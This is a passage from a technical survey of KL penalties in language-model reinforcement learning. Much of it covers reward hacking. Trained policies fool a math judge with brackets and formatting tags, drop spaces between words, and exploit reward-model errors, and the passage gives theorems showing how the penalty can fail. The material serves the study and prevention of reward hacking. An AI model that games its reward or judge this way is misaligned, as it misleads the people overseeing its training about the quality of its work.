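Using $k_1$ in the loss made little difference to the scores, as the theory predicts. With $k_1$, the 7-billion-parameter model drifted further from the reference policy than it did with no penalty, probably because of the added noise. Surprisingly, $k_3$ did slightly better than $k_2$ in all four columns, although $k_2$ has the correct gradient.

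The most likely explanation is that a coefficient of 0.5 was far too large. Both working penalties kept the models from learning most of what they could have, so the one that restrained them less performed better. Liu and colleagues did find that $k_2$ kept the policy closer to the reference and made training steadier. A fairer test would tune the coefficient separately for each estimate, or compare policies at the same KL divergence.

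That explanation doesn't undermine the results from Shah and colleagues. Larger coefficients lowered scores in their runs too, so $k_1$ in the reward probably didn't score higher just because it restrained the policy less.

Using $k_1$ in the reward may also have a different effect from using $k_2$ in the loss. The proof that they are equivalent treats a whole response as a single action. A loss that sums $k_2$ over tokens penalizes each token only for its own log ratio, whereas a penalty in the reward also penalizes an early token for any later drift it leads to.

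### Low-rank adapters as a restraint

How strong the KL penalty needs to be also depends on how many parameters training can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to some of its layers. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) used LoRA to train LLaMA-7B with PPO on general instructions, adjusting 16.7 million parameters, or about 0.2% of the model.

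A pool of language models compared the outputs with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions. The supervised model won 37% of the comparisons. After PPO with a coefficient of 0.02, the win rate was 46.7% with the plain log ratio as the penalty and 47.5% when negative log ratios counted as zero. PPO without a penalty won 48.2%. The PPO win rates are averages over three runs and differ only slightly, so the penalty apparently neither helped nor harmed.

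Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA itself restrains the policy, because most of the model cannot change. They lacked the computing power to test this by training the full model without a penalty. In their runs, however, LoRA alone did not keep the policy close to the starting model. By step 180, the KL divergence was six times as large without a penalty as with the ordinary penalty.

The lack of harm may be due just as much to the short runs. The reported win rates come from step 100. Win rates dropped significantly once the policy had drifted more than about 0.12 nats per token.

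LoRA seems to have preserved factual accuracy better than training all the parameters did. In short biographies, 39.7% of the supervised model's claims were correct, compared with 34.5% for a publicly released model whose parameters were all trained with PPO, 39.4% for LoRA with a penalty and 38.4% for LoRA without one. The fully trained model also wrote the longest biographies, with nearly twice as many claims as the supervised model, so its accuracy may be lower because the extra claims covered facts it had learned less well.

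LoRA has its own strength setting, a factor that multiplies the added matrices. Lowering it from 64 to the software's default of 1 reduced the win rate by about 6 points, so replacing the KL penalty with LoRA still leaves a setting to tune.

In the same experiments, $k_3$ in the reward gave a win rate of 49.0% without the collapse seen in the mathematics runs. The smaller coefficient, the shorter runs or the restriction of training to the adapters could explain the difference. The KL divergence still grew faster than under the plain log ratio, which suggests that $k_3$ in the reward restrained the policy only weakly here too.

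### What to monitor

Because the coefficient is so uninformative by itself, the KL divergence belongs in the training log, both in total and per token. The logged estimate can differ from the one used in the penalty. $k_3$ is much less noisy near the start of training, but the average of $k_1$ is safer after a large drift. Huang and colleagues also advise switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. Dropout makes the model assign different probabilities to the same text each time, so the measured divergence is unreliable.

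The raw reward should be plotted separately from the penalty. A flat reward with almost no divergence suggests that the penalty is too strong. In the LoRA experiments, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence over most of the range, as in earlier work. When Sun and colleagues deliberately pushed a policy away from its reference, this relationship broke down at about 0.16 nats per token. They suggest watching for such a break as a sign of overoptimisation, but win rates had already begun to fall by then, so it may come too late to be the only warning.

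Response length helps in interpreting the other measurements. Huang and colleagues found that their judge, GPT-3.5, chose longer summaries more often. One change to the reward calculation seemed to make the policy worse, but its main effect was to shorten the summaries. At equal lengths, the policies trained with and without the change did about equally well.

Measuring quality on held-out prompts requires a judge other than the reward model, as two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-parameter models show. They used the same coefficient of 0.05 as all the others but drifted about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model. Even after subtracting the resulting penalties of 2.5 and 4.3 points, their reward was higher than in the other runs, so they were the most successful by the training objective. But GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the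 time.

Checking the reward models before training would have given some warning. On pairs of summaries, the 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger sizes. Each run also had its own reward model, which may be one reason runs with the same coefficient drifted so differently.

Huang and colleagues read the summaries to find out what had gone wrong. The policy had stopped putting spaces between words and wrote strings such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The sentences still made sense and fitted the posts, so a person could recognise the fault at a glance, but no one could have identified it from the reward or the length.

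## Can a well-chosen coefficient prevent reward hacking?

A well-chosen coefficient prevents some reward hacking, mainly exploits that rely on text the reference policy would almost never write. It cannot guarantee more, because the KL penalty depends on how improbable a response was under the reference policy, not on whether it is good. Exploits in ordinary language require little drift from that policy, and if the reward model's errors can be extreme enough, no coefficient rules out such exploits. Several newer methods therefore change the form of the penalty, the reward or the training objective.

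### The case for the penalty

The main argument for the penalty, introduced in the first section, is that the reward model's scores are reliable on text from a policy that stays near the reference policy.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this intuition into a theorem. They start from a proxy reward that correlates with true quality over the reference policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising that proxy produces a policy with lower true quality than the reference policy. One of their examples is a traffic simulator that uses average speed as a proxy for short journey times. The two are correlated in ordinary driving, but a policy trained to maximise speed has cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows quickly while the cars behind them never get on.

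Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy reward and true quality, and let $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_q$ be their standard deviations, all measured on the reference policy's responses. Let $\Delta r$ and $\Delta q$ be the changes in the two averages after training. For a chat model that writes a single response, the theorem is

$$\frac{\Delta q}{\sigma_q}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta r}{\sigma_r}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1.$$

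Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of drift. The square root is the most that exploiting errors could add to the proxy reward. If the proxy reward has risen by more than that, true quality must have risen too.

In the earlier example with three responses, this guarantee is almost exact. At $\beta=0.5$, the guaranteed minimum rise in true quality is 0.416, and the actual rise is 0.417. However, the guarantee depends on $\chi^2$, which can be very large even when the KL divergence is small. As $\beta$ falls from 0.5 to 1/3, where the exploit makes up about a third of the output, the KL divergence rises from 0.5 to 4.4 nats, while $\chi^2$ rises from 57 to 107,000. A modest KL divergence is therefore poor evidence that the policy is still safe.

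The experiments are no more encouraging. Gao and colleagues found that a larger coefficient worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved from the initial model but did not improve quality at a given distance.

### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty can fail completely. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and ask how often the reference policy produces responses with extremely large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

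$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{ax}\,\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }a>0.$$

Financial returns are a standard example. The normal distribution is light-tailed, because its extreme values are much rarer.

Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed over the reference policy's responses and has a finite average. Then for any reward target and any limit on KL divergence, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. This part of the theorem does not assume that errors are independent of quality. If true quality is light-tailed, the largest possible improvement in it shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. The proxy reward can therefore grow without bound while the responses are no better than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

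The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high reward $t$, and raise the combined probability of all responses that score above $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Each of these responses is worth more than $t$, so the average reward rises by at least about $c$. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(r>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the whole expression goes to zero as $t$ increases.

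The table shows this calculation for $c=10$. In the invented heavy-tailed case, the reference policy's reward exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. The last column uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Reward threshold | Share of responses above it after training | KL with a heavy tail (nats) | KL with a normal tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 5,000 |
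| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 500,000 |

With the heavy tail, the average reward rises by about 15 points in every row. In the last row, the policy behaves exactly like the reference policy 9,999 times out of 10,000, and even at $\beta=10$ the penalty would be only 0.024 points. A larger coefficient would not help, because raising the threshold further shrinks the divergence. The formula for the best policy also shows this, since the highest possible value of the penalised objective is $\beta\log Z$, and with a heavy-tailed reward $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$.

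The result for light tails is much more hopeful. Suppose errors and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and the total reward has a continuous distribution. Then true quality under the best policy rises without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. Even a weak penalty is then enough, because a very high score usually reflects high quality as well as an error that raised it.

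### What real reward models look like

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's responses were both roughly normal. Starling's scores on random text were harder to classify, but random text is a poor stand-in for a reference policy.

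Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed for attacking language models. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's responses. Its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like Llama, would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise its average reward by about 0.02 points. At $\beta=0.05$, the KL penalty would be 0.67 points. If the scores of ordinary responses were normally distributed, a policy with the same divergence could raise its average reward by more than five standard deviations by favouring the high-scoring ones.

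Today's reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, although the search could not cover every possible string. A model with a limited context length has a finite set of inputs, so its scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but they could still behave that way over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues expect more trouble where rewards depend on outcomes in the world, since many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed.

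If reward models are light-tailed, the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think that errors are not independent of quality, so the encouraging theorem does not apply. Whatever makes a response score far too high may also make it bad. In the three-response example, the exploit is both the most overrated response and the worst, even though its error is only ten points and involves no heavy tail.

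Errors that average zero at every level of quality can still cause reward hacking. In an example from the paper, quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of average quality have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest have none. Very high scores then come almost entirely from responses of near-average quality with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores can't raise average quality by more than about one standard deviation.

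It is also unclear whether training would find a catastrophic policy. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post that presents the same theorem, one reader points out that the policy would have to produce some of the extreme responses during training. Rewards large enough to matter when the responses are so rare should then stand out in the logs. The reply accepts this, and the post now describes the problem as "difficult" rather than "impossible" to see from the policy's behaviour. The remaining worry is that future training methods might produce a policy that has learned such behaviour without ever displaying it.

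Kwa and colleagues also concede that these policies are only one family of high-scoring solutions, and that training would more likely increase both reward and KL divergence. Holding the divergence at a target, as the controller in the previous section does, wouldn't clearly prevent reward hacking. If a policy can adjust the quality of its normal responses, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme each hack is, then at a fixed KL divergence it can make its hacks more extreme by hacking less often or by lowering the quality of its normal responses. Once the reward is already large, lowering quality reduces it much less than hacking less often does, so Kwa and colleagues think true quality would probably end up near its starting level.

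### Natural text can still be harmful

The theorem concerns extreme rewards, but the penalty also has a weakness that doesn't depend on them. It penalizes improbable text the same way whether or not it is harmful, and harmful text isn't always very improbable.

The sign-flip bug in the GPT-2 experiments is the most vivid case. An earlier section described the result, a policy that wrote only sexually explicit text. The details of the bug explain why the penalty did not help. Reversing the whole penalised reward turns $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ into $-r+\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which rewards drift and would lead to gibberish. But as Ziegler and colleagues explain, the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The two reversals cancelled for the penalty and left

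$$-r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Training pushed the policy towards the text that labellers would rate lowest, while the penalty worked normally and kept that text fluent. For their sentiment policies, Ziegler and colleagues normally adjusted $\beta$ to reach a divergence of 10 nats. If the reference policy, which was trained on books, wrote something explicit in one of every thousand continuations, a policy that always did so would need a divergence of only $\ln 1{,}000$, or about 6.9 nats.

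The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggest that any labeller should be able to halt a training run, a remedy that does not involve $\beta$. They compare it to the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker stop the production line.

A reversed reward is unusual, but the same arithmetic applies to subtler errors. Suppose a 500-token answer about combining two medicines depends on a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". If training raises the probability of the wrong word from 1% to 99%, without changing how the rest of the answer follows from it, the KL divergence is 4.5 nats. At $\beta=0.05$, the penalty is 0.23 points. A slight change of style, at 0.02 nats per token, would total 10 nats and more than double the penalty.

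*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, offers a reason for optimism. It opens with a thought experiment in which somebody asks a powerful optimiser to get their mother out of a burning building, and the optimiser responds by blowing up the building. The post suggests that language models rarely fail in this way because their training methods shift probability between actions in small steps. A model that has learned to carry people out through the front door would not use explosives unless similar strategies had already worked during training. The post adds that this makes such failures less likely but not impossible, and that limiting changes in outcomes would be better than limiting changes in actions.

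One reply is that the KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. It keeps the text from turning into gibberish but does little to restrain the model's long-term plans, so the model could still write long, beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to a blatant reward hack.

The KL penalty applies to improbable plans as well as improbable words, but a plan can depend on a single decision, whereas gibberish is improbable at every token. If the reference policy would adopt a plan once in a million responses, always adopting it adds 13.8 nats of KL, a penalty of 0.69 points at $\beta=0.05$. The eleven tokens of gibberish discussed earlier would add about 76 nats, a penalty of 3.8 points. A coefficient can therefore easily eliminate the gibberish and still leave the plan with a net gain in reward.

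The post's argument about small steps is about whether the policy discovers an exploit, since training cannot reinforce one it never generates. This protection is useful, but it depends little on $\beta$ and weakens as runs get longer and models get better at thinking of unusual strategies.

The gap between actions and outcomes matters more when a policy acts repeatedly. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. If a policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, its individual actions look similar, but the patient's glucose level can move far outside the healthy range. They compared the usual penalty on actions with a penalty on both the situations the policy reaches and its actions in them. The table shows the true reward with the best coefficient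 for each penalty (higher is better).

| Training | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 |

Laidlaw and colleagues found that the usual KL penalty, with the best coefficient they tried, prevented disaster but gave no improvement over the reference policy. Measuring drift in the situations the policy reaches, instead of in its action probabilities, made far more difference than changing the formula for the divergence. The two measurements are equivalent for a chat model that writes one response and stops, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ once language models are trained over long conversations or with tools.

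### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of how much more probable a response has become. A response made a million times as probable therefore incurs only twice the penalty, each time it is sampled, of one made a thousand times as probable. A chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself, so it would be about a thousand times larger for the first response than for the second.

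Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain why this suits an imperfect reward model. (They are a different group from the Huang and colleagues whose Reddit experiments appeared in the previous section.) Write $w$ for a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The policy's average scoring error is then the reference policy's average of $w$ times the error. By a standard inequality,

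$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\text{error}|\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\text{error}^2\big]}.$$

The last factor is the error on ordinary responses, which one can measure. The chi-squared divergence limits how much worse this error can become as the policy moves. Penalising the divergence is a form of pessimism, the reinforcement learning principle of discounting a high score when little data supports it.

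Their method combines the chi-squared and KL penalties. At the optimum, with $z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1,

$$w+\ln w=\frac{r-z}{\beta},\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \ln w=\frac{r-z}{\beta}$$

for the KL penalty alone. If scores span $R$ points, the KL penalty lets a response become up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as probable, while the combined penalty limits the increase to roughly $1+R/\beta$ times. For a range of five points and $\beta=0.25$, the limits are about 500 million and 21.

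Applying both formulas to the three-response example gives the following results. True quality was 0.30 before training, and the best possible value is 1.

| $\beta$ | Exploit's share, KL | True quality, KL | Exploit's share, combined | True quality, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75% | 0.72 | 0.0008% | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 96.6% | −4.80 | 0.002% | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 100% | −5.00 | 0.008% | 1.00 |
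| 0.001 | 100% | −5.00 | 0.4% | 0.98 |

With the KL penalty, no coefficient raises true quality much above 0.72. The combined penalty does better over a wide range of coefficients, because it allows the policy to favour the better answer strongly without letting a one-in-a-million response dominate.

Huang and colleagues also construct a case with four possible responses. One is safe and common. Two are so rare that the preference data may well contain neither, so the reward model can give its highest score to the bad one. Below a certain coefficient, a policy with a KL penalty puts much of its probability on that response. They add that larger coefficients hold the policy too close to the reference, but this case does not really show that. With 1,000 comparisons and $\beta$ at about 0.14, the formula still puts 94% of the probability on the safe response. Their appendix gives a more elaborate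 case to cover every coefficient.

The combined penalty has a guarantee that the KL penalty lacks. With a suitable $\beta$, the guarantee requires the data to cover the good policy one hopes to match, but not every policy that training might reach. However, the ideal $\beta$ depends on quantities nobody knows in advance, so someone still has to choose a coefficient.

In practice the gain has been small so far. Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models against a small reward model and measured true quality with a larger one. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. With the best coefficients, the KL penalty reached 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread between repeated KL runs, although the chi-squared runs were more consistent and the chi-squared penalty generally worked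 across a wider range of coefficients. The larger reward model was also an imperfect measure, since the researchers found that a policy could hack it too.

A chi-squared penalty does little about the reward model's errors on text that is already common under the reference policy. In the earlier example, the reference policy uses a list in a third of its responses, and the reward model gives lists an extra half point. Using a list every time makes those responses only three times as probable, which is well within the limit. With the combined penalty at $\beta=0.05$, the policy would still use lists in 99.8% of responses.

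### Limiting the reward

Another approach leaves the penalty alone and reduces the benefit of very high scores. Fu and colleagues call their version preference as reward, or PAR. It compares each response's score with that of a reference response to the same prompt and passes the difference through the sigmoid function:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new response. It rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. A response that beats the reference by five points gets 0.993, and one that beats it by fifty gets almost exactly 1. Because the reward has an upper limit, catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur.

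In the three-response example, with the adequate answer as the reference, PAR changes the rewards from 0, 1 and 5 to 0.5, 0.731 and 0.993. The exploit's lead over the better answer was four times the better answer's lead over the adequate one, but now the two leads are nearly equal. At $\beta=0.05$ the best policy gives the better answer 97.7% of the time and the exploit 0.06%, so true quality is 0.97. The KL penalty is still essential here, but with PAR it has a much smaller error to outweigh.

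Fu and colleagues report that PAR beat competing methods by at least 5 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow general instructions, and resisted reward hacking through two passes over the training data. PAR needed only one reference response per prompt.

Limiting the reward does not correct the order of the responses. In the example, the exploit still has the highest reward, so a small enough $\beta$ would still favour it. Limiting the reward can also discard real information. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent whose true goal depends on rare large gains and losses. Clipping its reward would remove the agent's incentive to account for the size of those outcomes.

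### Avoiding sharp peaks

Gradient regularisation aims to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, without requiring it to stay near its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits are often sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change to a response, such as extra brackets, changes its score a lot. If the true quality of similar responses is also similar, a steep difference in their scores must be an error. They therefore subtract a penalty for steepness:

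$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\gamma\,\big\|\nabla J\big\|^2.$$

Here $\nabla J$ is the gradient of the expected proxy reward with respect to the model's parameters, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method estimates the penalty's effect by computing the gradient twice, once at the current parameters and once after a small step along the gradient. This added about 0.09 seconds to each update, which is small compared with the time spent generating responses.

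The table compares this method, used without a KL penalty, to training with the best KL penalty. The figures for general instructions are win rates from the experiments described earlier. The figures for mathematics are the share of correct answers after training with a language model as the judge, which was given the true answer and scored each response from 1 to 5.

| Task and model | Best KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
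|---|---|---|
| General instructions, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| General instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| General instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation's advantage was largest in mathematics, where policies without a penalty had learned to fool the judge with brackets and formatting tags, the sort of sharp error that the method targets. When the researchers repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on general instructions, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty most clearly with the less accurate reward models, but reference resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

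The size of the gradient may also be a useful warning sign. In a mathematics run without any penalty, it rose as the policy began to exploit the judge. The proxy reward was also rising then, so it gave no sign of the problem.

The method discourages sharp errors, but a reward model can also be wrong in a smooth way. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method might then favour the error while the gradient looks safely small, though they did not see this in their experiments. A bias towards longer answers could be one such error, since each extra sentence may raise the score only a little. Their mathematical argument also needs a meaningful measure of distance between responses, which is hard to define for text.

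## Is the penalty still needed when answers can be checked?

The penalty is often unnecessary when answers can be checked. By 2026, several prominent recipes for training models on mathematics, code and computer tasks used a KL coefficient of zero. A check on the answer is harder to exploit than a reward model, so there is less need for a penalty to prevent exploitation. Good reasoning may also lie far from the reference policy, and a strong penalty would make it harder to learn. These recipes still limit how fast the policy changes, but they compare it with the copy that wrote the latest training responses rather than with the original model.

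### What a check changes

A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as comparing an answer with the known solution or running tests on a program. Typically a response that passes earns 1 and any other earns 0.

This limits the reward an exploit can get. In the earlier example with three responses, the exploit did so much damage because it scored 5 and the better answer only 1. With a check, a wrong answer that passes gets the same reward as a right one. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 30% of the time and writes an exploit once in a million responses. The optimum multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so even as $\beta$ approaches zero, the exploit makes up only about 0.0003% of responses.

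The limit doesn't help with problems the model almost never solves. If the right answer appears once in a billion responses, the exploit is a thousand times as common, and at a very small $\beta$ the best policy produces the exploit 99.9% of the time. Keeping the exploit below half of the output requires a coefficient above about 0.07, which would suppress an equally rare correct solution just as much.

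Random errors in the check do less harm. If it accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, correct answers still earn more on average, so the errors slow learning without reversing it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out what a KL penalty adds in this case. Let $\ell$ be the log odds that the policy gives a bad answer, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ the same quantity for the reference policy. A penalty that counts only the total probability of bad answers changes $\ell$ at the rate

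$$\dot{\ell}=-\beta\,(\ell-\ell_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy, more strongly the further it has moved. This helps if the check is so poor that it favours wrong answers. When the check is accurate, the pull makes wrong answers more common than they would be without the penalty.

The penalty grows with length, so on long solutions it can outweigh the reward for a right answer. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, allows solutions of up to 20,480 tokens. At $\beta=0.05$, a drift of 0.01 nats per token over that length would subtract about 10 points, while DAPO's reward for a right answer is two points higher than for a wrong one.

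### Recipes without a penalty

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of removing the penalty. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5 models on about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems, without supervised fine-tuning first. With the 7-billion-parameter model, they compared a KL penalty in the reward, a KL penalty in the loss, and no penalty. The version with no penalty had the highest average accuracy on tests of mathematics and graduate-level science, and its responses grew longer. The penalty also slowed training and used computing power, since the reference policy has to evaluate every response.

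When Hu and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, the best of the settings they tried again had no KL term in the loss. This suggests that the penalty did badly with the other models not only because they started from plain pretraining, which gives a reference policy hardly worth staying close to.

Their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 48.1% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. A model that DeepSeek had trained from the same starting point scored 47.0% after ten times as many training steps. Their model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 83.3% to 84.9%, so it showed no obvious forgetting there. But MMLU questions also have right and wrong answers, so the result doesn't show whether the model got worse at conversation or creative writing.

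*DAPO* drops the penalty on the grounds that it is unnecessary when a model learning long reasoning can move far from its starting point. Its 32-billion-parameter model reached 50% on AIME 2024. The paper adds its techniques one at a time, starting from a GRPO run that scored 30%, but removing the penalty is not one of the steps. The result therefore shows that a model can do very well with a zero coefficient, but not how much of the gain, if any, came from dropping the penalty.

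*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open-weight model, says that the developers removed the KL term from GRPO "to accelerate RL improvement" in the stage that trains reasoning, which covers mathematics, science, code and tool use. The rewards in that stage are all pass or fail, though judge models supply some of them.

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) show the trade-off most clearly in *Tmax*. They trained models to do tasks in a computer terminal, such as repairing software or processing data, using automatic tests as the reward. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but led to a lower reward overall than training without one. They don't report the coefficient or the scores for these runs, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. For their main models, they set the coefficient to zero and looked for other ways to keep training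 stable.

Without a penalty, their 9-billion-parameter model's success rate on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 16.1% to 28.8%. It also improved on tasks outside its training, from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and from 73.3% to 91.1% on AIME problems, which it attempted with access to a terminal. At least in this case, the model did not need to stay close to its reference policy to generalise.

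In late 2026, researchers still differed on whether to use a KL penalty. *Terminal-RSI* (October 2026) trains terminal agents with clipped PPO and no KL penalty. *Regularized Score Centering* (November 2026) keeps a KL penalty but caps it, though training went about equally well without the cap on BabyAI, a set of simple instruction-following tasks.

### Evidence for keeping a pull

Some runs still need a KL term, though not always one measured against the original model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch using GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.04. There was no earlier model to use as a reference, so the penalty measured divergence from the snapshot that had generated the current batch of responses. When the reward came only at the end of a task, training without the penalty collapsed and the error rate rose. This supports limiting how far the policy moves while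 it learns from one batch, which is different from keeping it near its starting point. The same paper kept a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 for language models solving school-level mathematics problems.

Shah and colleagues also found that a small KL penalty stabilised training on responses generated by outdated copies of the policy. NVIDIA kept a penalty in its prolonged training, even though it also reset the reference model.

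Keeping the penalty does not guarantee stability, however. *ARMOR* (2026) continued training from the phase in which overoptimisation appears, using the best policy so far as the reference, and found that a reverse KL penalty was not enough to keep training both stable and improving. At $\beta=1$ the penalty held back useful changes as well as harmful ones. The paper attributes the failure to the weakness described earlier, that reverse KL does little to stop a policy from losing good responses. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) tries to prevent that loss with other measures of drift, such as forward KL.

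*GLM-5* is a more complicated case than its zero coefficient suggests. Training the model in several stages, each with its own goal, gradually eroded abilities from earlier stages. The developers therefore finished with a round of distillation, in which the model learns from its own earlier checkpoints. In place of a reward, each token that the model writes gets the value

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi},$$

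where $\pi_{\text{teacher}}$ is the probability that the earlier checkpoint gives the token and $\pi$ is the current model's. If the checkpoint gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the current model gives it 0.2, the value is $\ln 3$, or 1.1, and training makes the token more probable.

On average, this value is minus the KL divergence from the checkpoint, so the method is the usual penalty with a different reference policy and no reward. But the prompts come from the earlier stages, so the penalty acts directly on abilities the model may have lost, unlike one measured only on prompts from later training.

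### Smaller steps instead of a fixed anchor

PPO's clipping, described in the first section, partly replaces the penalty. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, prove that clipping has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty towards the previous policy with a separate coefficient for each sample. The coefficient is zero inside the clipping band and jumps at the edge to a value that cancels the gradient from the reward. In their tests on five simulated robot tasks, the two versions produced indistinguishable training curves.

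*DAPO* loosens this limit at the upper end. With the usual band of 0.8 to 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. The limit restricts rare tokens much more than common ones, and in early runs the policy soon gave nearly identical responses to some prompts. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 kept the responses more varied. Over ten rounds, a rare token can become about 12 times as probable with the new limit, compared with about 6 times with the old one.

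In RLHF the penalty also discourages gibberish. *DAPO* reports gibberish and repeated words in very long solutions, and attributes them to GRPO's averaging over each response, which gives each token in a long response less weight. Weighting all tokens equally made such text easier to suppress. DAPO also subtracts up to one point from the reward for solutions longer than 16,384 tokens. These remedies target specific faults, so the policy can still change in other ways.

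Hu and colleagues avoided the need for clipping by generating 8,192 responses at a time and updating the policy only once before generating new ones. At the time of the update, the policy is still identical to the one that generated the responses, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. In their tests, this worked better than making several updates with the same responses. Learning from fresh responses may also reduce forgetting, as *RL's Razor* found.

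### The gap between trainer and sampler

Even with one update per batch, the responses may not come from exactly the policy being trained. Large systems use one copy of the model, the sampler, to write responses and another, the trainer, to compute updates. The sampler runs on software built for fast generation, which rounds numbers differently from the trainer's software, so the two copies can give the same token different probabilities even with the same parameters. Many systems also let the sampler fall a few updates behind so that neither copy has to wait. Ivison and colleagues allowed a lag of up to four steps.

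This gap is an error in the data, whereas drift from the reference policy is the total change since training began, some of which is intended. The gap can be large before the first update, when drift is zero, and close to zero in a policy that has drifted by hundreds of nats.

Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.010 and the trainer gives it 0.001. The token turns up in the responses ten times as often as the trainer's probabilities imply, so its influence on the update is ten times too large. The standard correction multiplies the token's contribution by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's, here 0.1. *GLM-5* applies this correction when the ratio is between 0.5 and 2, and ignores the token otherwise. (The report calls the upper limit $\beta$ and sets it to 2, which has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.)

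Ivison and colleagues used DPPO, a variant of GRPO that uses the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. They left out tokens for which this difference exceeded 0.1. The table applies the ratio rule and the difference rule to three invented tokens.

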